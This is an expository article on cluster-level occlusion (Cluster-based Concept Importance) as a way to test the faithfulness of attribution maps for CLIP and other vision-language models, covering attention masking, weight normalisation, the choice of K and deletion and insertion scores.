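# Cluster-level occlusion as a faithfulness test for attributions in vision-language models

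## Attribution maps, faithfulness and the idea of occlusion

Cluster-level occlusion tests which parts of an image a vision-language model relied on to produce an output. A vision-language model is a neural network that handles pictures and text together. The tester sorts the picture into groups of similar small squares, hides one group at a time and records how much the output changes. The resulting scores form an attribution map, which gives each region of the image a number for how much it contributed to one output and is usually shown as a coloured overlay. Other techniques also produce attribution maps, and the maps can disagree, so researchers need a way to check a map against the model's behaviour. They can do this by hiding parts of the image too. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) applied cluster-level occlusion to CLIP, a model that matches images with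 text, under the name Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI).

### How the models take in an image

The CLIP models discussed here process images with a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this architecture, which applies a network designed for sequences of words to pieces of an image. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. CLIP ViT-B/16 divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 16 by 16 pixel squares, giving 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches, each about half a per cent of the image. A linear map turns the colour values of each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a vector for the patch's position. In the paper's base-size model, each token has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

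In front of the patch tokens the network places one more, the CLS token (for "classification"), which corresponds to no part of the picture. It starts out as the same learned vector for every image. Whatever it holds at the end about a particular image has therefore come from the patches, and it comes by way of attention. In each layer, token *i* computes a number a_ij for every token *j*, and a softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Token *i* then adds to itself a weighted sum of what the other tokens supply:

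$$\Delta z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(a_{ik})}$$

Here v_j is a linear transform of token *j*. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. After the last layer, the CLS token's vector represents the whole image. The patch tokens exchange information in the same way, so a late-layer token from a bird's wing may also contain information about the water around the bird.

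CLIP pairs an image encoder of this kind with a text encoder. Each ends in a vector, **z** for the image and **t** for the text, and the model's verdict on how well the two match is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \cos(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{z}^\top \mathbf{t}}{\|\mathbf{z}\|\,\|\mathbf{t}\|}$$

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP is called a contrastive model because training raised the cosine similarity of matching pairs and lowered it for all the mismatched pairs in a batch. The developers had first tried to predict the words that accompany an image. Switching to matching images with texts made learning about four times as efficient, measured by how quickly accuracy on the ImageNet classification benchmark improved.

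To classify an image, CLIP computes its cosine similarity with one text per class, such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name. It multiplies these cosines by a learned factor of at most 100 and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. An occlusion test can give different results for the same region depending on whether it tracks the cosine or the probability. Suppose an image scores 0.30 with one text and 0.28 with the only alternative, and the factor is 100. The probabilities are then about 88 and 12 per cent. If hiding a region lowers both cosines by 0.05, the similarity to the first text falls by a sixth, but the probabilities do not change.

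A generative model such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL answers in text. The two kinds of model are close relatives on the visual side: LLaVA-1.5, one of the models in *DEX-AR* (2026), joins a CLIP vision transformer to a language model called Vicuna. But the output is a different object. Given an image I and a question q, the model assigns a probability to a response y one token at a time, each token depending on those before it:

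$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

A fall in this probability is the counterpart of a fall in cosine. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much an image contributes by keeping the model's original response fixed, replacing the image tokens with a neutral filler and measuring the drop in the response's log-probability. This drop is harder to interpret because each word's probability also depends on the earlier words. If the model has already written that a man is wearing a badge, the final answer "police officer" can stay probable without the image because the earlier text supports it.

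### Three ways of making a map

Gradient methods compute how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in each pixel or token, in the simplest case as the absolute value of the derivative, |∂F_c(x)/∂x|, where F_c is the score for class *c*. Attention methods combine the network's internal attention weights α_ij across layers to estimate how much of each patch reached the final representation. Perturbation methods, which include occlusion, change part of the input and observe how the output changes. These categories vary between papers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which benchmarks 13 methods, puts Grad-CAM and similar techniques, which weight a network's internal feature maps, in a separate family, while *DEX-AR* classifies Grad-CAM as a gradient method.

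Attention maps, gradients and perturbation all have known weaknesses. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes attention maps as easy to compute but often noisy, with hotspots that have no causal role. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) notes that gradients in deep networks can be unstable. Perturbation avoids that problem but requires running the model on many altered images.

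Different attribution methods can produce very different maps for the same model, image and answer. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the relevant evidence is an officer's cap. Counting only direct contributions to the answer ranks the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the model's intermediate words ranks it 51st, and adding up all paths ranks it 2nd. The last ranking best matches the evidence a person would use, but that doesn't establish whether the model used it.

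### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, while plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

A bird shows the difference. Agarwal and colleagues report an image of a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, that CLIP labels correctly by relying on the surrounding water. Now imagine an attribution map that neatly outlines the bird. Most viewers would take it for a good map, and it would be wrong about the model. Anyone who trusted it would expect CLIP to recognise the same bird on a lawn. A map with its red patches over the water would look like a mistake and would be the faithful one. (The evidence that CLIP relied on the water is itself a CCI map, so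 as a finding about CLIP the case is only as good as that method.)

Human ratings cannot establish whether a map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if the raters knew how the model worked, nobody would need the explanation; since they do not, their ratings measure plausibility. Comparing a map with a box that annotators drew around the object also measures plausibility. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of a car on a road. If a classifier relies partly on the road to predict "car", a map that includes the road is correct, but comparing it with the car's bounding box would lower its score. Confusing plausibility with faithfulness does most harm when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful account of the reasons.

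One can test an attribution map by erasing parts of the input. Erasing the part that the map ranks as most relevant should change the model's decision, while erasing the lowest-ranked part should not. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if its scores predict the effects of those interventions to within ξ. The definition also requires that training has prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. Faithfulness therefore depends on how the input is altered, and a map that predicts the effect of turning regions grey may fail to predict the effect of blurring them. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg consider strict faithfulness a "unicorn", because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will deviate from it on some inputs.

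### Occlusion and its two roles

Occluding image regions became a way to study neural networks with *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether an image classifier identifies the object in a scene or only uses its surroundings. They slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Plotting these probabilities by position gives a map of where the classifier is sensitive. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. In a picture of a car, the square had its largest effect over the wheel. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model does locate objects, though the figure supporting this conclusion contains only three images.

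The two researchers also used this experiment to test the accuracy of a technique they had developed for picturing what a feature map inside the network responds to. They covered the image region that appeared in a picture and watched the activity of the corresponding feature map. The activity dropped strongly, which they took as validation of the technique.

Researchers still use occlusion to produce attribution maps, by hiding each region in turn and recording how much the output changes. They also use it to score maps from any method, by hiding the regions a map ranks highest and checking whether the output changes as much as the ranking implies.

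Petsiuk and colleagues used it for both in one paper. To produce a map, their method RISE covers the image with N random masks M_i, runs the model f on each masked image, and gives each pixel λ the average confidence of the model over the masks that left the pixel visible:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" introduced the deletion AUC now in common use. The paper scored its own maps and those of other methods by removing pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and measuring how fast the class probability fell.

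When the same kind of experiment both produces an attribution map and scores it, the score may partly reflect the similarity between the two procedures. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which a brute-force search for the removal order with the best possible score would itself yield an explanation closely related to occlusion. An occlusion map therefore starts with an advantage over a gradient map in an occlusion test, and the size of that advantage depends on how similar the two procedures are. They differ in the CCI study, which Agarwal and colleagues published at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. The method makes its map by blocking attention inside the model, while the test replaces pixels with noise.

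Occlusion methods differ mainly in such choices. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods with a single scheme of three settings: how the method removes a feature, which model behaviour it tracks, and how it summarises the changes as a score per feature. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of the image with a grey square, tracked the probability of the correct class, and used the plain value at each position as the score.

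### What access each kind of occlusion needs

Hiding pixels requires only the model's outputs. The tester edits the picture, submits it and compares the answers, so this works on any model that accepts an image. Hiding tokens requires changing the computation after the model has divided the picture into patches, for instance by deleting patch tokens or by changing the numbers a_ij before the softmax. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) describes AtMan, a method that changes these numbers. To hide tokens, the tester has to run the model herself, which is possible with CLIP, LLaVA and other models whose weights are public. Gradient and attention methods need the same access.

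*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) observes that many strong multimodal models let users only send inputs and receive outputs. Closed commercial models therefore allow only pixel-level occlusion. CCI in its published form cannot be used on them because it relies on the model's own patch tokens for both clustering and masking. A tester could take clusters from an open model and paint over the matching pixels, but the clusters would then reflect similarity as represented in the open model.

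*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) nonetheless runs pixel-level tests on closed models, masking objects in images given to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. With its best masking strategy, the method ranked the right object first in 67 per cent of cases for Gemini, compared with 50 per cent for the open model LLaVA and 37 per cent for a baseline that picks the object in the centre. The paper infers that more advanced models attend more precisely to what is relevant. But the top-ranked object counted as right if it matched one chosen in advance, so the figures are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

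A closed model may also not return the token probabilities that are useful for an occlusion test. One post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that token log-probabilities are not supported with reasoning models, while another, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports obtaining them with reasoning effort set to "none". These are users' reports, not official documentation. When a model returns only text, the tester can record little more than whether the answer changed. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) uses this method and finds that masking image regions changed the answer in 59 per cent of cases for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 75 per cent for GPT-4o and 86 per cent for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If masking a region lowers the probability of an answer from 95 to 60 per cent, the model will usually still give that answer, so the tester would have to repeat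 the query many times to detect the drop.

Unlike a cosine similarity, a generative model's reply can also mention the missing content. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) replaced whole images with uniform grey for six closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For each of five models, at least 99.3 per cent of replies stated that the shapes in the question were absent.

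## How cluster-level occlusion works

CCI carries out cluster-level occlusion on a CLIP model without any training and without changing the model's weights. (In parts of the paper Agarwal and colleagues also call it Concept Cluster Importance and Class-Conditional Importance.)

Hiding a group of patches together can reveal effects that hiding them one by one would miss. If sixty patches show water, hiding one may barely change the model's output. Hiding all sixty tests whether the output depends on the water as a whole.

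### The steps of CCI

The image encoder first processes the complete image into N patch tokens **z**_1 to **z**_N. Agarwal and colleagues do not say which layer they use, but the tokens are probably the output of the last layer, because they come from the same sequence as the CLS token that represents the image.

K-means clustering then sorts the tokens into K clusters, C_1 to C_K. The algorithm starts from K provisional centres, assigns each token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its tokens, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. In this way it looks for a partition with a small total squared distance

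$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in C_k} \|\mathbf{z}_i - \boldsymbol{\mu}_k\|^2$$

where μ_k is the mean of cluster *k*. The paper's examples use K = 7. With the 196 patches of CLIP ViT-B/16, a cluster then contains 28 patches on average, a seventh of the image, though sizes can differ a great deal. Every patch belongs to exactly one cluster. The formula contains no term for where a patch lies, so location matters only as far as the vectors themselves carry traces of it. Water to the left and right of a bird can share a cluster, and so can two separate birds.

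To hide cluster *k*, CCI changes the attention numbers a_ij before the softmax, in every layer *l* and every head:

$$\hat{a}^{(l)}_{ij} = \begin{cases} a^{(l)}_{ij} & \text{if } j \notin C_k \\ -\infty & \text{if } j \in C_k \end{cases}$$

Since exp(−∞) is zero, the cluster's tokens receive no attention weight. The softmax still makes the remaining weights sum to one, so hiding a cluster also scales up the attention to everything else. Suppose the CLS token gives 60 per cent of its weight to water, 30 per cent to a bird and 10 per cent to the rest. With the water hidden, the same attention scores give 75 per cent to the bird and 25 per cent to the rest. The output therefore changes both because the water is missing and because the remaining tokens get more weight.

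The encoder now produces a different image vector, and CCI compares it with the same text vector **t**. If s is the cosine similarity for the full image and s_k the similarity with cluster *k* hidden, the similarity drop, the weight of the cluster and the map are

$$\Delta s_k = s - s_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \Delta s_j}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, m_k$$

Here m_k is a mask that equals 1 on the patches of cluster *k* and 0 elsewhere. Because the clusters do not overlap, the last formula gives every patch the weight of its own cluster. CCI then enlarges the 14 by 14 grid to 224 by 224 pixels for display and scoring.

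An invented example with four clusters shows the arithmetic. The full image has a similarity of 0.30 with the text.

| Hidden cluster | Similarity s_k | Drop Δs_k | Weight w_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Water | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Rocks | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Sky | 0.31 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

The bird's weight of 0.77 is its share of the summed drops, not its share of the similarity. Hiding the bird removed only a third of the similarity, from 0.30 to 0.20. If all the drops had been a tenth as large, the weights would have been the same, although the match would hardly have depended on any single cluster. A CCI map therefore shows how the clusters compare within one image, but not how much the model depends on them.

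The text is used only at the end of the calculation. The clusters and image vectors don't depend on it, so one run on the full image and K runs with one cluster hidden in each are enough for any number of texts. With K = 7, eight runs provide a map for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. However, the clusters cannot adapt to the text. If a text mentions a dog's red collar and the collar falls into the same cluster as the dog, the map cannot colour the collar separately.

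### Blocking attention and dropping tokens

If no token can attend to a cluster C in any layer, the encoder's output is exactly what it would have been without C's patch tokens. The proof compares a masked run, which keeps every token but blocks all attention to C, with a reduced run, which never contains C's tokens. Induction over the layers shows that after each layer, every token outside C, including the CLS token, has the same vector in both runs.

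The claim holds before the first layer because the encoder computes each token only from the colours of one patch and the vector for its position.

Now suppose the claim holds at the input of some layer. The number a_ij depends only on tokens *i* and *j*, so it is the same in both runs whenever both tokens lie outside C. In the masked run the attention weights of a surviving token *i* are

$$\hat{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_{m \notin C} \exp(a_{im})} \;\; \text{for } j \notin C, \qquad \hat{\alpha}_{ij} = 0 \;\; \text{for } j \in C$$

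The reduced run has the same weights because its denominator never included terms for C. Token *i* therefore adds the same weighted sum of the same vectors in both runs. The rest of the transformer layer, normalisation and a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. So the surviving tokens leave the layer with identical vectors, and the claim also holds for the next layer.

After the last layer, the CLS token is the same in both runs, and so is the cosine similarity. The tokens of C still attend to the other tokens in the masked run, but no token outside C attends to them.

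The proof holds only if each remaining patch keeps its original position vector. If the program renumbered the remaining patches from 1, a patch from the bottom right corner could receive the position of one from the middle. Dropping tokens also saves some computation. Each patch is absent from one of the K reduced runs, so with K = 7 those runs process 1,176 patch tokens in total, compared with 1,372 if the program only blocks attention.

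The final representation must also come only from tokens outside the blocked cluster. CLIP meets this condition because it reads the CLS token. SigLIP, a contrastive model with a different training loss, has no CLS token and combines its patch tokens in an additional attention step, so a tester would have to block the cluster there as well. Agarwal and colleagues show CCI maps for a SigLIP model, but they write their formulas for a CLS token. In LLaVA, the language model that writes the answer reads the patch tokens directly, so a tester would have to withhold the cluster's tokens from it as well as block the cluster inside the image encoder.

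The equivalence fails if only the CLS token is blocked from attending to the cluster, because other patches can still attend to the hidden patches and pass the information on. For example, a two-layer network might represent "bird" with one number, which is 1 in a bird patch and 0 in a water patch and the CLS token. In the first layer, the water patch attends to the bird patch with a weight of 0.3 and so picks up 0.3. In the second layer, the CLS token attends to the water patch with a weight of 0.5 and receives 0.15 of the bird signal, even though it never attends to the bird patch itself. CLIP ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, so it has many more of these indirect paths.

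It is unclear which of these computations CCI performs. The formula in the preprint blocks attention from every token in every layer, but in the next sentence Agarwal and colleagues mention only that the CLS token can no longer gather information from the cluster. A shorter workshop version from 2026 has the same formula, which they again describe as blocking the CLS token's attention. In the supplement to the CVPR version, however, they say that they mask only in the final transformer block, so CCI does not need K + 1 complete runs of the encoder.

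The table compares the three computations for an encoder with 12 layers and K = 7. The last column counts how many times a layer is run, including the runs for the full image.

| Where CCI blocks attention to the cluster | Same as dropping the tokens? | Routes that stay open | Layer computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every layer, for all tokens | Yes | None | 96 |
| In every layer, for the CLS token only | No | Through other patches | 96 |
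| In the last layer only | No | Through other patches, and through what the CLS token has already gathered | 19 |

In the last layer, blocking all tokens from attending to the cluster has the same effect as blocking only the CLS token, because nothing uses the other tokens' output afterwards. But attention in the eleven earlier layers can already have copied information from the bird patches into the CLS token's vector, and that information remains because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. If most of the information arrived in those earlier layers, masking the cluster in the last layer could produce a small drop even when the output depends heavily on that cluster.

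Masking patches in every layer for all tokens shows how well the image and text would match if those patches had never entered the encoder. Masking them in just the last layer shows how much the CLS token takes from those positions in its final step. Only masking in every layer is occlusion in the sense of Zeiler and Fergus, who covered part of the image before feeding it to the network.

The supplement is probably the best evidence for what the program did by the time of CVPR, because the remark explains a measured running time, but it does not establish how Agarwal and colleagues obtained their main scores. The preprint and the workshop version contain the same ImageNet scores next to the every-layer formula. Agarwal and colleagues also describe the regions in the preprint's summary as "masked out in the input", which fits that formula better than masking in the last layer. The CVPR page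 links to the paper, the supplement and the preprint, but not to any code that would resolve the matter, though a reader can still get a map with a clear meaning by dropping the tokens herself.

### When the weights change sign

A negative drop means that the image matches the text better with the cluster hidden, so it identifies content that counts against the text. However, if the negative drops outweigh the positive ones, the sum of all the drops is negative, and normalising by it reverses the ranking of the clusters.

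One of the failures that Agarwal and colleagues discuss is an image from the ImageNet class "park bench" that CLIP classifies as a squirrel. Their map for the predicted class centres on a squirrel in the picture. Suppose someone instead computes a map for "park bench" and obtains these drops (the numbers are invented):

| Hidden cluster | Drop Δs_k | Weight w_k |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | 0.02 | −1.0 |
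| Path | 0 | 0 |
| Trees | −0.01 | 0.5 |
| Squirrel | −0.03 | 1.5 |

The drops sum to −0.02. Hiding the bench was the only change that reduced the match with "park bench", but the bench has the lowest weight. The squirrel has the highest weight, although hiding it increased the match the most. The map would therefore show the squirrel in red as the main evidence for a park bench.

Weights also become unstable when the sum is close to zero. If the squirrel's drop were −0.011, the sum would be −0.001 and the weights would be −20, 0, 10 and 11. If it were −0.009, the sum would be 0.001 and the weights would be 20, 0, −10 and −9. A difference of 0.002 in one similarity would therefore reverse the sign of every nonzero weight. At exactly −0.010, the sum would be zero and the weights would be undefined.

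These results follow from the published formula. A program could avoid some of them by clipping, or replacing every negative drop with zero before dividing. Neither the preprint nor the workshop version mentions clipping, and nobody outside the project can check for it without public code. Agarwal and colleagues also do not report how often the sum is negative. A negative sum should be rare for the class that CLIP predicts, because an image that matches a text well usually contains regions that support the match. The risk is greater for the correct label of a misclassified image. Agarwal and colleagues compute their maps for the correct label unless they state otherwise, so their evaluation includes such cases. Frequent reversals seem unlikely given CCI's good average scores.

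Clipping would prevent the reversal, but it would also hide the clusters that count against the text. In the park bench example, it would give the bench a weight of 1 and everything else 0. It would also fail when no drop is positive, since the sum would then be zero. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values is safer. It would give 0.33 for the bench, 0 for the path, −0.17 for the trees and −0.50 for the squirrel, which preserves the signs and the order. The simplest option is to report the drops themselves, which a reader can also compare between images.

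### The choice of K

K determines how detailed a map can be. At K = 1 the only cluster is the whole image, and every patch receives the weight 1. At K = 196 each patch is its own cluster, and the method becomes ordinary patch-by-patch occlusion. In between, a low K can merge the object with part of its surroundings, so no drop can be attributed to the object alone. A high K can split one object into several similar clusters. Hiding only a bird's head or only its body may then have little effect, because the other is still visible.

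In the supplement, Agarwal and colleagues say they chose K = 7 to balance efficiency against interpretability. They report that the deletion curves and their AUC stay stable from K = 3 to K = 10, while running time grows. Over this range, the average cluster shrinks from about 65 patches to about 20.

This result is more reassuring about the benchmark score than about individual maps, because the score averages over many images and quite different maps can produce the same area under a curve. Suppose K = 3 puts the water and the rocks around a water ouzel into one cluster, while K = 7 separates them. Both maps might do equally well on deletion, but only the K = 7 map could show whether CLIP relied on the water or on the rocks. Agarwal and colleagues use CCI for this kind of question.

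The effect of a fixed K also depends on the image and the model. A photograph of an aircraft against a clear sky may have only two or three natural groups. K-means will still return seven clusters, and it may split the sky into several that differ only slightly. Hiding one of these leaves the rest of the sky in view, so the map can understate the sky's importance. CLIP ViT-B/32, to which Agarwal and colleagues also apply CCI, divides the image into only 49 patches. Seven clusters therefore average seven patches each, and each patch covers about two per cent of the image.

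K-means can produce a different partition when it starts from different centres. The supplement's check varies K but does not address this. A tester can address it by running the clustering several times with different starting centres and values of K, computing a map for each run and averaging the maps. If a region scores high in every map, its score is not the result of one accidental grouping. The averaged map is also finer than any single map, because patches that share a cluster in one run may be in separate clusters in another.

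Cluster size matters too, because each patch receives the full weight of its cluster rather than a share of it. If occluding a cluster of 60 patches causes a drop of 0.06 and occluding one of 6 patches causes a drop of 0.03, the small cluster has five times the effect per patch, but its patches get half the weight in a CCI map. This also affects the order in which a deletion test removes the patches.

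### Superpixels, object masks and embeddings

Testers divided images in other ways before they had access to a model's own patch tokens, and some of these methods, such as superpixels, are still in use. A superpixel is a connected region of pixels with similar colours. SLIC, a common algorithm for computing them, runs a form of K-means on the colour and position of each pixel. LIME, an explanation method from 2016, hides random combinations of superpixels, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses each superpixel's coefficient as its score.

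Agarwal and colleagues object that superpixels do not correspond to the way the model represents the image. This matters where colour is a poor guide to content. Superpixels may merge a white swan with the snow behind it, or split a zebra into stripes. However, they do not depend on the model under test, so two models can receive the same regions, and any difference between their maps then comes from how the models respond. With CCI, the regions also change from model to model. Each of the 18 CLIP variants that Agarwal and colleagues compare has its own clusters, so part of the difference between two maps may come from the grouping.

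Object masks divide the picture into things that people can name. PixelSHAP, the method used to test GPT-4o and Gemini, outlines the objects with a segmentation model, hides various combinations of them, and compares each new answer with the original. An object's score is a Shapley value, a weighted average of the difference it makes when added to combinations of the other objects. Only objects that the segmentation model outlines can receive a score. If it outlines the bird but not the water, no score can show that the vision-language model relied on the water.

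*Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) chose object-like regions because people found the explanations from an earlier method, Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery, difficult to understand. The new version, for convolutional networks, finds its concepts with the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation model, and adds a masking technique to reduce the noise that conventional masking introduces. Studies with human subjects favoured it over existing methods. Recognisable regions make a map easier to read, but the network may divide the image differently, and people's preferences cannot show which division matches the network's processing.

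The main argument for using clusters of patch tokens is that they come from the model's own representation. A cluster can include parts of the image that do not touch, such as all the water around a bird, and areas of the same colour can fall into different clusters if the model represents them differently. Cluster boundaries follow the patch grid, so a thin object such as a fishing line shares its patches with whatever lies behind it. Clusters also need not match nameable objects. If one contains a bird's feet, a wet stone and some reflections, a large drop when it is occluded shows that the mixture matters, but not which part does.

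Patch tokens exchange information, so a token's vector also reflects other patches. In vision transformers, even tokens over plain background can carry information about the whole image. Two tokens may therefore be similar because their patches look alike or because they carry the same context. A strip of water next to the bird could join the bird's cluster for the second reason.

The harm from this mixing depends on where CCI blocks attention. If CCI blocks the cluster in every layer for all tokens, the mixing affects only the choice of patches. The encoder runs again from the beginning without those patches, so a drop measures the effect of the actual content at those positions. If CCI blocks attention only in the last layer, the mixing also affects which information is removed. Hiding the water tokens then removes some information about the bird that they had collected, while information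 about the water remains in the bird tokens. The resulting map would describe the tokens at the end of the network, and a viewer who read it as a map of the picture could attribute the effect to the wrong place.

### Forerunners of CCI

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) had already built masks from a transformer's patch embeddings in *ViT-CX*. They explained the predictions of image classifiers, which choose among fixed classes, and wanted to use the content of the embeddings instead of the CLS token's attention to them.

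For ViT-B/16, the embeddings form a table with 196 rows, one per patch, and 768 columns. CCI groups the rows, whereas ViT-CX starts from the columns. Each column has one value per patch, so it can be laid out as a 14 by 14 grid. ViT-CX takes the 768 columns after the attention step of a chosen layer, usually in the last block, enlarges each to the size of the image and rescales its values to between 0 and 1. Each column becomes a soft mask, which dims some parts of the image and leaves others bright.

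Many of these masks are nearly the same. Xie and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.92 between pairs of masks over the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They therefore merge similar masks with agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly joins the closest pair until the distance between them, one minus the cosine similarity, exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 leaves about 63 masks on average. The number differs by image, so ViT-CX has no fixed K. Masks from ResNet50, a convolutional network, vary much more, and Xie and colleagues warn that merging them would lose a good deal of information.

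ViT-CX then multiplies the image by each mask M_i and runs the classifier. It adds weak random noise to the dimmed areas, because a blacked-out region can reveal the object through its outline. The score of a mask for class *y* is

$$s_i = f(y \mid X \odot M_i + \epsilon_i) + \big[f(y \mid X) - f(y \mid X + \epsilon_i)\big]$$

where f is the classifier's score for the class and ε_i is the noise, strongest where the mask is darkest. The bracket measures how much the noise alone lowers the score on the full image. Adding it back is meant to leave only the effect of the mask.

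A pixel's value in the map depends on the scores of all the masks that leave it visible. A plain sum would favour pixels that many masks leave visible. If every mask scored about 0.95, a pixel visible in 40 masks would reach 38, while one visible in 20 would reach 19, regardless of what either pixel showed. Xie and colleagues call this pixel coverage bias and correct for it. They find it especially damaging when many small parts of an image each suffice for the prediction, since nearly all masks then have high scores.

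Transformer Input Sampling (2023) also derives its masks from the transformer's own activations. It runs the model on only some of the patch tokens instead of dimming pixels. This works because a transformer can accept any number of tokens, and it avoids the need for replacement pixels. CCI removes content in the same way if it blocks attention in every layer for all tokens, as the induction shows.

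Using a transformer's own representations and removing tokens therefore both predate CCI. CCI changes how patches are grouped. It uses a few clusters with hard edges and assigns each patch to exactly one, so pixel coverage bias cannot arise. CCI also needs far fewer runs, eight at most. A direct implementation of the ViT-CX formula needs about 127 for 63 masks, with one run for the original image and two for each mask (one with the mask and one with only the noise). However, each patch in a CCI map is measured only once, and there are no overlapping masks to offset a poor grouping.

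CCI also reverses the test in ViT-CX, scoring a cluster highly if hiding it weakens the match, whereas ViT-CX scores a mask highly if the part left visible is enough for the prediction. Suppose a picture shows a goldfish in a bowl, and a classifier can recognise the class from either the fish or the bowl. ViT-CX gives the fish a high score because the fish alone is enough for the prediction. An occlusion score for the fish is close to zero, because the classifier can still recognise the class from the bowl when the fish is hidden.

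## Deletion and insertion scores

A deletion test hides an image step by step, starting with the regions that an attribution map ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and reveals the regions in the same order. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion. Each test's score is the area under its output curve. These two scores are the basis for Agarwal and colleagues' claim that CCI is more faithful than other methods.

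### The two curves

Let x^(0) be the full image, x^(k) the image after *k* deletion steps, and F the output that the tester tracks. For insertion, let u^(0) be the empty canvas and u^(k) the canvas after *k* steps. With *n* equal steps along an axis of length 1, the trapezoid rule gives the two areas:

$$\text{Deletion AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{F(x^{(k-1)}) + F(x^{(k)})}{2}, \qquad \text{Insertion AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{F(u^{(k-1)}) + F(u^{(k)})}{2}$$

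Each area is roughly the average height of its curve. Suppose a classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9, and four deletion steps in the order set by one map reduce it to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The deletion AUC is 0.325. If another map's order gives 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the AUC is 0.69, which counts as worse. Both curves start at 0.9 and end at 0.1 because the original image and the fully deleted image are the same for both maps. When a test runs to the end, two maps' scores can therefore differ only because of the order of removal.

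Deletion and insertion scores can conflict for the same map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion gives better scores to maps that pick out a few regions sharply, while insertion gives better scores to spread-out maps, which add useful secondary information to the canvas. With a finer grid, the paper's own attribution method improved on deletion, from 0.097 to 0.090, but worsened on insertion, from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper favors deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary picture far from it. That advantage shrinks as deletion proceeds, since an image with half its pixels replaced is no longer close to the original.

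### From pixel flipping to RISE

The test began as pixel flipping, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They switched pixels to their opposite value and compared the fall in the classifier's output with the scores the explanation had given those pixels. This is practical for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels. But a photograph of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, and changing one usually has no measurable effect.

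Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to photographs by removing small squares. They treat a map simply as an ordered list of locations r_1 to r_L, with the most relevant first. A function g then destroys the content at one location after another:

$$x^{(k)} = g(x^{(k-1)}, r_k)$$

In their experiments g fills a square of 9 by 9 pixels with random values from a uniform distribution. They chose noise because they consider a region relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they repeated each run ten times to reduce the effect of chance. They removed 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image, because they were interested only in whether a map puts the right regions at the top. Their summary measure is the area over the curve:

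$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

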